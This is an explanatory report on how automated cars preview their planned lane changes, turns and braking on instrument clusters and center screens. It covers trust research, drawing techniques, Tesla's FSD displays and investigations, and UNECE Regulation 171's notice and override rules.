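# Trajectory and Maneuver Previews on Instrument Clusters and Center Screens

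## What is a maneuver preview, and what is it for?

A maneuver preview is a display of what a car's automation plans to do next, shown before the car does it. For example, suppose a car is steering itself along a highway behind a slow truck while its driver watches the road. An arrow into the left lane lights up on the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel, and about three seconds later the car moves over and begins to pass. Those three seconds are the preview's lead time. A preview can also be a line along the road ahead or a message that the car is about to slow, and it may appear on the center screen in the middle of the dashboard or on the windshield.

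The arrow lets the driver in this scene relax, because the lane change won't be a surprise. It also gives the driver a chance to check the mirror and, if a motorcycle is there, hold the wheel straight to stop the lane change. How much each use matters depends on who is responsible for the driving.

### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets the usual scale for classifying such cars, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself in all conditions). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times. According to the SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education coalition, the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car is driving even with both feet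 off the pedals, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving Level 2 systems, also leaves responsibility with the driver throughout, because these systems may fail to recognize some conditions on the road.

At Level 3, called conditional automation, the driver does not have to supervise the driving but must take over when the car issues a warning called a takeover request. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, states that the driver "must be available to take over upon request."

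Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the line between Level 2 and Level 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous", though it is clearly defined on paper. They point out that a person who has stopped watching the road may not know what to do when asked to take over, and they ask how anyone could follow the car's interactions with traffic without a display of its status and a preview of its actions. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, criticizes researchers for concentrating on takeovers and neglecting the long stretches of driving between them. Most previews appear during those stretches, when a Level 2 driver is responsible for catching the car's mistakes but a Level 3 driver may be reading a book.

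### From sensors to steering

A car that drives itself past a truck has to detect, predict, plan and act, in roughly that order. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, describe a standard version of the sequence, and in the highway scene it would go like this:

1. **Detect.** Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), maps and satellite positioning feed a model of the surroundings. Software picks out the truck, the lane markings and a car some way back in the left lane.
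2. **Predict.** The software estimates where each of these will be over the next few seconds. The truck will probably hold its speed, and the car behind will probably not accelerate into the gap.
3. **Plan.** From those estimates the software selects a maneuver, here a pass on the left, and computes a planned path, the line along which the car is to drive over the next few seconds. With times attached, the path becomes a trajectory, which also fixes speed and braking.
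4. **Act.** Steering, motor and brakes carry out the plan.

A preview shows the result of the third step, the planned path, so mistakes in the first two steps carry into it. If detection misses the truck, the planner will keep the car in its lane, and the preview will show a straight line ahead. The preview doesn't show mistakes in the fourth step, such as when a car slides on ice even though its plan may have been good. The plan can also change after the arrow appears, because the software continually repeats all the steps as traffic moves.

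The same screen usually shows other messages that drivers and researchers can easily confuse with the preview. Surrounding information shows what the car has detected, such as a truck ahead, the lanes and the car behind. A status indicator, often a small steering wheel that changes color, shows whether the automation is on. Neither shows what the car will do next. A drawing of the truck doesn't show whether the car will brake behind it or pass it, and a green steering wheel means only that the car is steering. UNECE's list of what a driver must learn from the car has separate entries for the system's status, a maneuver under way and an intended maneuver, and only the last is a preview. A takeover request isn't a preview either, because it calls for action by the driver rather than announcing an action by the car.

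### Where the driver has to look

The instrument cluster and the center screen are head-down displays that sit below the windshield, so the driver must look away from the road to read them. A head-up display puts an image in or near the driver's view of the road. An augmented-reality head-up display makes its graphics appear fixed to the places they refer to, so a planned path seems to lie on the road.

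According to research that Colley and colleagues review, people driving manually keep their lane and control their speed better with head-up displays than with head-down ones. The drawbacks of head-up displays are clutter, distraction and, in cars on sale at the time of the review, small size. Volkswagen's image measured 217 by 88 millimeters, far too small to cover the road scene.

The 2024 text of UNECE Regulation No 171 excludes the dashboard and instrument panel from the areas where a supervising driver should be looking. If the driver looks away from the relevant areas above 10 km/h, the system must respond within five seconds with a request to look back. A preview on the cluster therefore has to be understandable at a glance. For the same reason, a good result with a path that seems to lie on the road does not necessarily apply to a small drawing of that path behind the wheel.

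### Failures that trigger no warning

The software can issue a takeover request only if it detects that something is wrong. A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect and so does not warn about.

Recent crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provide real examples. FSD is a Level 2 system that, according to NHTSA, relies exclusively on cameras. In March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes findings that include further crashes in which the system did not detect that its view had degraded, did not alert the driver in time, or both. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it. Where an alert came too late, the failure was not strictly silent, but the alert may have made little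 difference to the driver.

How long a driver has to react in such a case depends on the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes, or the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) that is 120 meters from a stopped truck has four seconds. If the software has missed the truck, no alarm will sound, but the planned path will already run through the truck's position. A driver who sees both the path on the display and the truck on the road has a clue that the software has missed it.

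The clue is harder to notice on a head-down display. The display doesn't show the truck that the car failed to detect, so the path looks normal until the driver compares it with the road. If the display shows only the path, without speed or braking, the driver also can't tell whether the car plans to stop before it reaches the truck.

### Reassuring and alerting

When the car's plan is good, a preview should reassure the driver enough that they don't intervene. Carsten and Martens list six goals for the displays and controls of automated cars, including reducing uncertainty and stress and avoiding "automation surprises". Their examples of such surprises include a car that speeds up as it leaves the motorway just before a curve, and one that stays still when the car in front pulls away. A preview makes the first of these less surprising, though it cannot make it safe.

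A preview should alert the driver when the automation's plan is bad, so that the driver can see what is coming and brake, steer or switch the automation off without being asked. NHTSA has taken up this purpose in a second investigation of Tesla. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened the investigation, covers reports of cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. Some of the drivers who complained alleged that they had no warning of what the car intended to do, and some lane changes into oncoming lanes appeared to leave little chance to intervene. In a follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA set out to test whether indications of the system's "intended driving responses" are accurate, conspicuous and timely enough for a driver to supervise safely and step in. These are allegations and questions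 so far, and the investigation was still running when Electrek covered it in March 2026.

The two purposes can conflict because the software cannot label a bad plan as bad. If it could detect the error, it would normally select another plan. A wrong arrow therefore looks the same as a right one, and only the driver can tell them apart, by looking at the road.

Reassurance may make drivers less likely to check the preview. Most plans are good, so a driver who has seen the car follow several hundred arrows correctly can reasonably conclude that checking them is wasted effort. UNECE raises the same concern in the introduction to its regulation, which says that the better a system performs, the more its driver will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

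Detail on the screen can have the same effect. Carsten and Martens describe a Tesla display that showed surrounding vehicles, lanes and road markings. They say it is interesting to watch and builds trust, but it holds the driver's eyes and mind for longer, and drivers can tell what the car has failed to detect only by noticing what is missing from the picture. They judge it better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready to intervene, and arguably more appropriate at Levels 3 and 4. They were writing about information on the car's surroundings, but an elaborate drawing of the planned path would probably raise the same difficulty.

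A preview designed only to alert drivers, with early, insistent notice of every lane change, encourages them to brake or steer when the car would have handled the maneuver. These interventions make the ride less comfortable and may be unsafe in dense traffic.

The conflict may be avoidable, because a preview also gives the driver something definite to check and a few seconds to check it. A driver who knows what the car normally plans at a given junction might notice an unusual plan sooner. Experiments can show whether drivers actually do this.

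### Why a rise in trust is not enough

Many of those experiments measure trust, often by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the system." A higher score may not be a success. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains that people can misuse automation by relying on it inappropriately, or disuse it by rejecting capabilities it has. Trust calibration is the match between how much a driver relies on the automation and how reliable it is. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines the ideal case as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do, which eliminates both misuse and disuse.

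More trust therefore helps a driver who had too little but endangers one who already had enough. Carsten and Martens consider overtrust more dangerous than distrust, since a distrustful driver at least stays attentive. They also note that calibration alone has limited value, because a driver can have very low and perfectly calibrated trust in a very unreliable car.

Trust scores can also differ when the car's driving is the same. Colley and colleagues showed 216 people the same recorded ride through the German city of Ulm, some with the car's planned path on a simulated augmented-reality windshield and others without it. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.11 with the path and 3.54 without it. The car's reliability cannot explain this difference, and we cannot tell from the scores which group's trust better matched that reliability.

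How drivers act on their trust matters more. According to research reviewed in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trust automation more tend to watch the road less, and too much trust impairs their response to emergencies. In an earlier simulator experiment that Carsten and Martens describe, participants who had already experienced hands-off lane keeping with automatic speed control were willing, without any encouragement, to watch a video for 43 percent of their motorway time under high automation.

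Questionnaire answers are an uncertain guide to such behavior. Carsten and Martens cite a simulator study by Miller and colleagues in which many people intervened after saying the car could handle the situation, while others did nothing after saying it could not. A person may also willingly hand over the driving without being ready to take it back, so *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats reported trust, actual use, understanding of the system's limits and readiness to take over as separate things.

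Trust can fall while supervision improves. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier experiments on dashboard symbols that showed how uncertain the automation was. A simple humanlike symbol raised trust in the experiment by Beller and colleagues, while a set of bars lowered trust in the one by Helldin and colleagues, and drivers took control sooner. Neither symbol was a maneuver preview, but a designer who went by trust scores alone would have rejected the bars, which may have been a good display for a driver whose job is to catch errors.

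A better sign of success is that drivers leave correct maneuvers alone and step in on wrong ones while there is still time. An experiment in which every plan is correct can test only whether drivers leave correct maneuvers alone, so a driver who trusted the car blindly would get a perfect score.

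## How is a planned path turned into something a driver can read?

A car's planner produces a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions. Display software has to turn those positions into a picture a driver can understand at a glance.

### From a list of positions to a picture

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes research planners that output one point every half second over the next three or six seconds. Each plan is a list of 6 or 12 points, with each point's distance ahead of the car and to the side.

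The display software first needs a time horizon, which is how far into the future the drawing extends. If it is too short, the driver gets little notice. Cristovao, in *First images of FSD Beta 10.13 surface, revealing improved vehicle path*, recalls that Tesla's drawn path once reached only a couple of car lengths ahead, until an update extended it. A ten-meter path, roughly two car lengths, covers 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h and about a third of a second at 100 km/h.

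A longer horizon gives the driver more notice, but the far end of the path is less reliable. Song and colleagues measured how much each new plan differed from the previous one over the same stretch of time. For SparseDrive, an existing planner, the difference was 0.85 meters at three seconds and 1.99 meters at six. In turns, it was 2.90 meters at six seconds, close to the width of a lane. The measure combines sideways and lengthwise differences, so the path would not necessarily jump sideways by that much.

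At 100 km/h, points half a second apart in the plan are 14 meters apart on the road, so the software joins them with a smooth curve. To draw the curve from directly above, it only has to scale the distances, but for a chase view, from a virtual camera above and behind the car, it has to apply perspective. If the camera looks straight ahead from height *h*, a point on the road at distance *d* appears *f* × *h* / *d* below the horizon, where *f* sets the magnification. A point twice as far away appears half as far below the horizon, so the last seconds of the plan take up very little of the screen.

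The car keeps moving between plans, so the software has to shift and rotate the old points to match, or the whole path will be out of place. In the same tests, SparseDrive produced nine plans per second, while an older planner called UniAD produced 1.8 on different hardware. A car at 100 km/h travels 3 meters between plans at the first rate and 15 meters at the second.

Small differences between plans also make the line flicker. Song and colleagues reduced these differences with a planner that generates 18 candidate paths, finds the one closest to the previous path, and uses it to compute the new plan. At six seconds, this cut the disagreement between plans from 1.99 to 1.61 meters, and from 2.90 to 1.93 meters in turns.

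The display software could instead blend each new plan into the existing drawing, but that delays the display of real changes. Suppose the drawn line moves a fifth of the way toward the new plan at each of nine updates per second. If the planner switches from going straight to changing lanes, the line takes 11 updates, or 1.2 seconds, to move 90 percent of the way to the new plan. That is more than a third of a three-second lead time.

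Planners that reuse old plans have a similar problem. In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an old plan can mislead the planner when its driving command changes, for example from "straight" to "left", so their software ignores plans made under a different command. *Not All History Helps* (2026) adds that old plans may also no longer apply when the car brakes, stops or restarts. Drivers need an up-to-date preview at these moments. The display should probably smooth out small wobbles but redraw as soon as the car plans to change lanes or stop.

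### Why braking is hard to draw

A car traveling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 meters per second, covers 27.8 × *t* meters in *t* seconds if it holds its speed. If it brakes at 2 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency, it covers *t*² meters less. After three seconds of braking, it has slowed to 78 km/h, a change the driver would feel.

The table shows how small this change is on a screen. The top-down view fits 100 meters of road into 50 millimeters. In the chase view, the camera is 5 meters above the road and 10 meters behind the car's nose, which appears 60 millimeters below the horizon.

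| Time ahead | Steady speed | Braking | Difference on the road | Difference in top-down view | Difference in chase view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 28 m | 27 m | 1 m | 0.5 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 2 s | 56 m | 52 m | 4 m | 2 mm | 0.6 mm |
| 3 s | 83 m | 74 m | 9 m | 4.5 mm | 0.7 mm |

In the chase view, easily noticeable braking moves the end of the path by less than a millimeter on the screen. In the top-down view, it shortens the path by 4.5 millimeters, but the driver has no second path to compare it with. The shorter path could just as well belong to a car driving steadily at a lower speed.

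A lane change is easier to see because the driver can compare the path with the lane markings instead of estimating a distance. If the car will be 3.5 meters to the left in three seconds, the end of the path moves 4.5 millimeters sideways in the chase view. It moves less than 2 millimeters in the top-down view, but it still crosses a lane marking and ends in another lane.

### Lines, pointers, arrows, icons and words

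A ribbon, a continuous strip along the planned path, shows clearly where the car will go. It can show a lane change, a turn or a swerve around a parked van without a separate symbol for each, but it shows speed poorly.

Pointers that mark the car's position at fixed times, such as Toyota's trajectory pointers, restore some of the timing information. With marks one, two and three seconds ahead, the gaps are all 28 meters at a steady speed, but shrink from 27 to 25 to 23 meters in the braking example. The shrinking gaps show that the car will slow down, but a driver would have to judge the spacing of small marks, so pointers are likely to work better for hard braking than for gentle braking.

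An arrow pointing into the next lane leaves out nearly all of the path's geometry, so it is quick to read, but the driver can't tell whether the car will move in ahead of a motorcycle or behind it. A brake icon shows that the car will brake, but not how hard or where it will stop. Text can add a reason, such as a merging truck, but it takes longer to read than a symbol and keeps the driver's eyes off the road.

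Designers can combine these formats. Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Beta 11.3.1 for Regular Testers [Release Notes]* (2023) reproduces Tesla's description of an update that added short texts about upcoming maneuvers. The update also added chevrons along the path, with opacity and speed that showed how strongly the car would slow. A solid line marked where it would stop.

The software can also color each stretch of the path by the acceleration planned there, which puts the braking information where the driver is already looking. The same colors then can't represent something else, such as the car's confidence level.

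### Drawing a curve by its shape or by its force

A display can draw a bend as sharply as the road curves or as sharply as the driver will feel it. With the second approach, a gentle motorway curve looks sharper at high speed. *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, by Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues, compared the two approaches on German roads. The researchers were concerned about silent failures, such as when a car fails to detect a bend and shows a straight road.

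The test car could not steer itself, but participants were told that it was automated. A trained driver drove the car, a right-hand-drive Opel, while each participant sat on the left, where a German driver normally sits. The participant wore a hat with a cover on one side that hid the driver's hands.

In a first study, 24 people rated 29 curves without any display. The sharpness they expected a display to show had a correlation of 0.81 with the car's sideways acceleration. The researchers could not tell whether these expectations followed the acceleration or the curve's actual sharpness, because the car took each curve at a set speed and the sharper curves generally produced more acceleration. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a display should draw curves according to force.

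A second study therefore used another 24 drivers and two speeds. Participants traveled six times along a 21-kilometer test route with 15 curves, including motorway ramps. A 7-inch display in front of them showed a road that could bend in 13 steps to either side. On the first two runs, participants used a slider resting on their legs to match the picture continuously to the road ahead. On the other four, the display ran automatically, twice with each approach.

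The approaches differed most in wide curves. In a curve with a radius of 857 meters, the geometry version reached step 9 at any speed. The acceleration version reached step 3 at 130 km/h and step 1 at 90 km/h, because sideways acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed and was about half as high at the lower speed.

Speed did not significantly affect how people used the slider. On average they moved it up to step 8 in wide curves and step 12 in narrow ones. Most also preferred the geometry version when they had to choose, and they rated it as more useful but not significantly more satisfying. Its advantage was clearest in wide curves and on slow runs, where the acceleration version showed an almost straight road. Rittger and colleagues acknowledge that a different scale might have made the acceleration version more competitive.

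The slider also revealed a timing problem. Participants held it at its maximum past the sharpest point of the curve, while the automatic display was already returning to straight.

This result applies fairly directly to instrument clusters, since the screen was small and in front of the participant, but it shows only which picture people find appropriate. The researchers used satellite positioning to trigger prepared animations and never showed a wrong curve, so they could not test whether anyone would notice one. The preferred version also looks the same whether the car will slow down for a bend or enter it too fast.

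### The plan as an arrow on the road

Engineers at the Honda Research Institute built an interface that draws the output of a working planner. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) describes how the planner first lists the likely ways nearby traffic could develop. For each one, it calculates a trajectory (acceleration and sideways position over time) that balances safety, progress and comfort. It then selects the trajectory that best combines these three aims with likelihood.

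The result appears on a 14-inch screen in front of the steering wheel of a driving simulator. The screen shows a model of the car from behind, the lane markings and vehicles the system has detected, and the planned trajectory as an arrow on the road. A red arrow beside another vehicle means the system predicts that the vehicle will change lanes.

The model's turn signals and brake lights copy those of the actual car, but only the turn signals give advance notice, coming on three seconds before a lane change. The brake lights show braking that has already begun.

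The drawing has an unusual purpose here, because the driver can correct the prediction behind the plan. In one test drive, a sports car was stuck behind a slow truck in the right lane. The system did not predict that the sports car would pull out, so it planned to continue straight. The driver looked at the sports car and pressed a button, which told the system to treat its lane change as certain. The arrow switched to a lane change, and the test car was already moving over when the sports car pulled out.

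In another test drive, a van was approaching the end of an entrance ramp, and nothing on the screen suggested that the system expected it to merge. The car slowed smoothly with the driver's input, but without it braked strongly once the van had entered the lane. A driver would want to know about strong braking in advance, and the useful clue here was the missing red arrow beside the van rather than the planned path alone.

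The developers ran these demonstrations themselves and had not yet done a user study. The driver sometimes reported a vehicle that the system had already taken into account, because both had only a few seconds to recognize the situation. If a developer who knows the interface well can miss its predictions in that time, an ordinary driver probably will too.

### Showing that the path is uncertain

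A solid line makes the plan look settled, although the far end of the path may well change. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tried to show that uncertainty in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Their two online studies used videos of a simulated augmented-reality windshield, not a head-down display.

In the first study, 280 people watched a two-minute ride through a simulated city. Twelve groups saw the future paths of their own car and other vehicles, and a thirteenth saw none. The paths were single lines, double lines marking the vehicle's edges, or cones that widened with distance. Some faded out toward the far end, some changed from blue to red, some did both, and some did neither. Faster vehicles had longer paths because they cover more ground in the same time.

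The researchers found no significant differences between the designs in trust, perceived safety or mental workload, and none of the designs differed significantly from showing no paths at all. People reported understanding the system somewhat less well when paths faded out. One participant thought the double lines could be mistaken for headlights. The researchers chose a single colored line for their next study, partly because earlier research had also favored color.

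Another weakness of the simulated colors was that they always ran from blue near the vehicle to red at the far end, whatever the traffic was doing. They could show a viewer that the distant future is less certain than the near future, but not that the car was having trouble with a particular junction. Colley and colleagues mention an alternative that does change with the situation. In an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, the planned path lost color intensity when the situation was unclear.

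In the second study, 238 people watched almost seven minutes of real driving, overlaid with the output of real prediction and planning software. Those who saw the car's own planned path rated their trust at 3.71 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 among those who did not. They also found it slightly clearer what the car would do next (5.10 versus 4.90 out of 7). The earlier Ulm experiment found lower trust when the path was shown on the windshield, so the effect may depend on details of the ride and how the path is drawn.

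One participant wrote that the uncertainty colors made them doubt whether the car could drive. The colors are meant to raise that doubt when the car is having trouble driving. But the study did not compare cars of different ability, so we can't tell from it whether the colors made people doubtful at the right times.

### What a drawing can hide

Drivers can easily mistake the navigation route for the planned path. The route is the sequence of roads to the destination and may cover hours of driving, while the planned path covers only a few seconds. Both can appear as colored lines, sometimes on the same screen. For example, a driver can split the screen between the map and Tesla's Reality View, which shows where the car is set to turn or park.

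The route and the planned path can differ. Suppose the route takes the next exit, but a line of trucks blocks the exit lane and the planner keeps the car where it is. A driver who looks at the route will expect the car to leave the motorway, while the planned path runs straight on. A car can also have a path without a chosen route. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, a car with no destination selects the "most probable driving path" or suggests a destination. On a support page with the same title, Tesla tells drivers to check for a blue line that represents their driving path, so drivers have to know which line that is.

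Because the plan can change, a drawing may also be correct when it appears and wrong a second later. The driver can't tell from a solid line how likely this is, or whether another option scored almost as well in the planner. The Tesla manual warns drivers never to predict when or where the system will stop or continue through an intersection, but the 2023 display marked the stopping place with a line. A driver can use such a line to check the car's current plan, but can't rely on the car to stop there.

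The drawing can differ from what the car is doing even when the plan has not changed. Many cars use one program to propose a path and another to work out the steering and braking needed to follow it. If the display shows the proposed path, it may leave out adjustments made by the second program. Smoothing and slow redrawing add further differences. Tesla cautions in its manual that the visualization "may not be a holistic representation" of everything the system takes into account. An object missing from the screen is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the car failed to detect the object.

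People may not notice when the displayed path differs from the one the car follows. In the second Ulm study, a person drove the car throughout and software calculated the planned paths after the ride, so the paths on the video were not the ones the car was following. The researchers believed the differences were minor, and no participant mentioned any.

### Planners trained end to end

An end-to-end planner is a single neural network that learns to turn camera images into a driving path, without engineers writing rules for each maneuver. The planners in *Don't Shake the Wheel* are end-to-end. They still output points, so the software can draw a ribbon in the usual way.

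Arrows and text are harder to produce, because the network may have no separate step that selects a maneuver such as "change lanes left". Some newer models output their reasoning in words alongside the path, but the evidence so far suggests that this text would be an unreliable preview.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared the steering and acceleration that models described with the paths they then planned. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of all the models tested, but its description fully matched its path in only 14 percent of scenarios, compared with 30 to 39 percent for general-purpose models without special training in driving.

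*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) looked at direction alone. In two Alpamayo models, whether the text mentioned left or right was almost no help in predicting which side the path ended on, so a driver reading it would do little better than guessing. Another model, AutoVLA, did much better, so the problem isn't inherent in the approach.

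*Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews methods for making a driving model's words match its path. Some reward the model during training when the two match, and others use monitors that flag or reject mismatches while the car is driving. The paper notes that most of these methods encourage agreement without guaranteeing it.

A simpler solution for a preview is to have the display software ignore the model's explanation and work out the message from the path. If the path crosses the left lane marking, the software shows a left arrow, and if the points along the path get closer together, it shows a braking icon. The preview would then at least match the plan. The software could not work out from the path why the car was braking, so a display that gives reasons would still depend on the model's explanation.

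## What do cars on the road show, and what must they announce?

Carmakers mostly decide what a preview looks like. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 171, a Level 2 car must visually notify the driver of a lane change or turn that it proposes or starts by itself, but the notice can be a line, an arrow or a few words. Tesla's newest display illustrates what a carmaker can add to or leave out of such a notice.

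### Tesla's Reality View

In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to early-access users, with a new display called Reality View. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the display shows the car's planned turns and parking spots. At a roundabout, a floating arrow marks the exit the car will take.

The arrow can give the driver more information than a turn signal. Suppose a roundabout has exits 25 meters apart and the car will take the second one. The signal makes sense only after the car has passed the first exit, which leaves three seconds before the turn at 30 km/h. An arrow could show which exit the car will take before it enters the roundabout. Nedelea gives no lead time, so it's unclear whether Tesla's arrow appears that early.

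Drivers can show Reality View on the whole screen, split the screen between it and the map, or show only the map. With only the map, they presumably see the route but not the floating arrow.

Drivers can also swing the virtual camera around the car. A left turn goes to the left of the screen when the camera is behind the car, but to the right when the camera is in front, looking back. A driver who has moved the camera could misread the next turn at a glance, so a fixed view from behind is probably safer while the car is moving.

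The new version also has a quieter cabin mode, and the sound of the turn signal fades after a few clicks. The clicks let a driver who is watching the road know about a turn or lane change without looking at the screen. Once they fade, a driver who missed them has to notice a light or a picture.

### The parking space the driver didn't want

The YouTuber Sawyer Merritt tried the new version on a drive of about 25 minutes. While the car was parking itself, he could see which space it had picked, but he wanted a different one. According to Nedelea, tapping the other space did nothing. Merritt had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn the automation back on before the car parked there.

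The preview worked here, since Merritt knew the plan early enough to object to it. But he could not use the display to change the plan while the automation was on. This causes a short delay in a parking lot, but on a motorway, a driver who had to leave automated mode, tap a screen and restart the system would be looking away from fast traffic.

Merritt's switch to manual driving also shows why intervention counts can be misleading. He took over because he preferred another parking space, not because the car had made a dangerous mistake. Without the preview, he might have intervened later or let the car finish. This was a single drive with early-access software, and Tesla could make the spaces selectable in an update.

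A driver's past actions can influence some of the car's later plans. The new version can slow down for speed cameras, and if a driver overrides it twice at the same camera, the car saves the preference. It also uses the driver's parking history to help choose a space. Influencing future trips in this way is different from being able to refuse a maneuver the car has just announced.

Other makers may preview different maneuvers or give drivers more control over them, but where regulators set a minimum, every maker has to meet it.

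### Who starts the maneuver

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, counts 61 parties that apply UN Regulation No. 171. The United States isn't one of them, so Tesla doesn't have to meet these requirements there.

UNECE defines a maneuver as a change in trajectory that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Lane changes and turns count, but braking behind a truck does not. The duty to announce a maneuver depends on who starts it.

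| Type of maneuver | Advance notice to the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated: the driver commands it | No specific requirement, since the driver already knows | The car doesn't start it |
| Driver-confirmed: the car proposes it | Visual notice, with enough time to confirm | The car doesn't start it |
| System-initiated: the car announces it | Visual notice, with enough time to reject it | The car may carry it out |

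The last column shows why the notice matters more for system-initiated maneuvers. Suppose the cluster shows an arrow for passing a truck, but the driver is looking at a road sign and misses it. If the maneuver needs the driver's confirmation, the car stays behind the truck, but if the driver can only veto it, the car may pull out without the driver knowing beforehand. The evidence on interventions, later in this report, includes experiments that compare approving a maneuver with vetoing it.

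UNECE's original regulation, which took effect in September 2024, named system-initiated maneuvers but left most of the rules for them blank. A revision, the 01 series, added the detailed rules. The wording described below comes from UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024). The revision has since passed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) lists an adopted change to the proposal, so some of the final wording may differ.

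Under the revision, a car may start a maneuver by itself only on a highway or its slip roads. UNECE defines a highway as a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. A car that chooses its own exit from an ordinary roundabout, as Tesla's does, would therefore probably need the driver to command or confirm the maneuver.

The car must also tell the driver whether it can currently start maneuvers by itself or has to wait for a command or confirmation. Otherwise, a driver could mistake an announcement for a question and expect the car to stay in its lane until they answer.

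### How early the notice must come

For system-initiated maneuvers, the original UNECE regulation required information at least three seconds ahead "where possible". A later supplement removed the references to these maneuvers to prevent misreadings, and GlobalAutoRegs records that all 41 parties present voted for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* indicates that British experts proposed removing the references from the original version. The three-second clause has therefore probably been removed, although older copies of the regulation still include it.

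The UNECE revision calls for enough notice for the driver to understand both the maneuver and the traffic, but it sets no fixed time. The notice should account for how complex the maneuver is and how many other road users are present. A driver may need only a moment to check a lane change on an empty motorway, but the same arrow should come earlier when a motorcycle is approaching and a van is merging ahead. The car may shorten the notice if a collision is imminent or if the message would conflict with information about a maneuver already under way.

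This standard fits the driver's task better than a fixed number, but it is harder to check. Manufacturers have to explain their timing to the authority that approves the car, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about what is enough. A driver who changes cars may also find that the arrow appears a second later than it did in the old one.

UNECE's wording makes the timing even less strict. In its regulations on these systems, a car must always meet a "shall" requirement, but conditions on the road may sometimes prevent it from meeting a "shall aim to" requirement. The car *shall* inform the driver visually, but it only *shall aim to* do so with sufficient notice. The requirement on the time to reject a maneuver uses "shall be designed to", which means that authorities mainly check the design rather than measure the result.

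Lead time also depends on which moment counts as the start of a lane change. In UNECE's original text, the "lane change manoeuvre" starts when a front tire crosses the lane marking, after the car has already begun moving sideways. The turn signal must normally warn other road users for at least three seconds before that crossing.

A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has its tires about 0.85 meters from the marking. At 1.5 m/s², the highest sideways acceleration that UNECE allows for a lane change on a straight road, the car covers this distance in 1.1 seconds. At a gentler 0.5 m/s², it takes 1.8 seconds. If the signal comes on three seconds before the crossing, the driver could feel the car start to move only one to two seconds later. A preview with a nominal lead time of three seconds may therefore give much less than three seconds of warning before the car starts to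 move. Lead times for two systems are comparable only if they are measured to the same point in the maneuver.

### What counts as a notice

In the revision, UNECE states that turn signals do not satisfy the requirement for visual information about a proposed maneuver. A blinking arrow on the cluster looks the same whether the driver or the car switched it on, so a separate message makes it clearer that the car is proposing a maneuver.

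For a system-initiated lane change, the car must add a non-visual signal, such as a sound or a vibration, unless it has established that the driver saw the visual message. This matters for head-down displays because a driver watching the road may not see the cluster. UNECE does not specify the sound. Some authorities might accept turn-signal clicks, but clicks that fade after a few seconds would be weak notice.

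The car may also start a system-initiated maneuver only if it has detected that the driver's gaze was appropriate to the maneuver shortly beforehand. For a move to the left, the driver would presumably need to look at the left mirror or the lane beside the car. The car may not start a maneuver of this kind within seven seconds of telling the driver to look back at the road.

A driver has to read the notice on the cluster and then look up and check the traffic. If the notice gives three seconds of warning, a symbol that takes two seconds to read uses up most of it. An early sound and a simple arrow would leave more time to check the mirror.

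A look in the mirror doesn't prove that the driver has understood the plan, since a driver could glance out of habit and miss the motorcycle. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but can't directly detect a wandering mind.

### Rejecting, stopping and canceling

A driver must have enough time to reject a system-initiated maneuver in an "easily accessible way" or to resume driving without assistance. Under the UNECE revision, the car may attempt a rejected maneuver again only if circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

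The car must also end a maneuver when the driver steers, unless the driver is steering along with it or making a small correction, such as avoiding a pothole. Overriding the steering must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

These rules let the driver refuse a maneuver but not choose an alternative. A driver who would rather pass the truck after the next exit can refuse the lane change now, but may have no way to tell the car to wait. Merritt had much the same problem when he wanted a different parking space.

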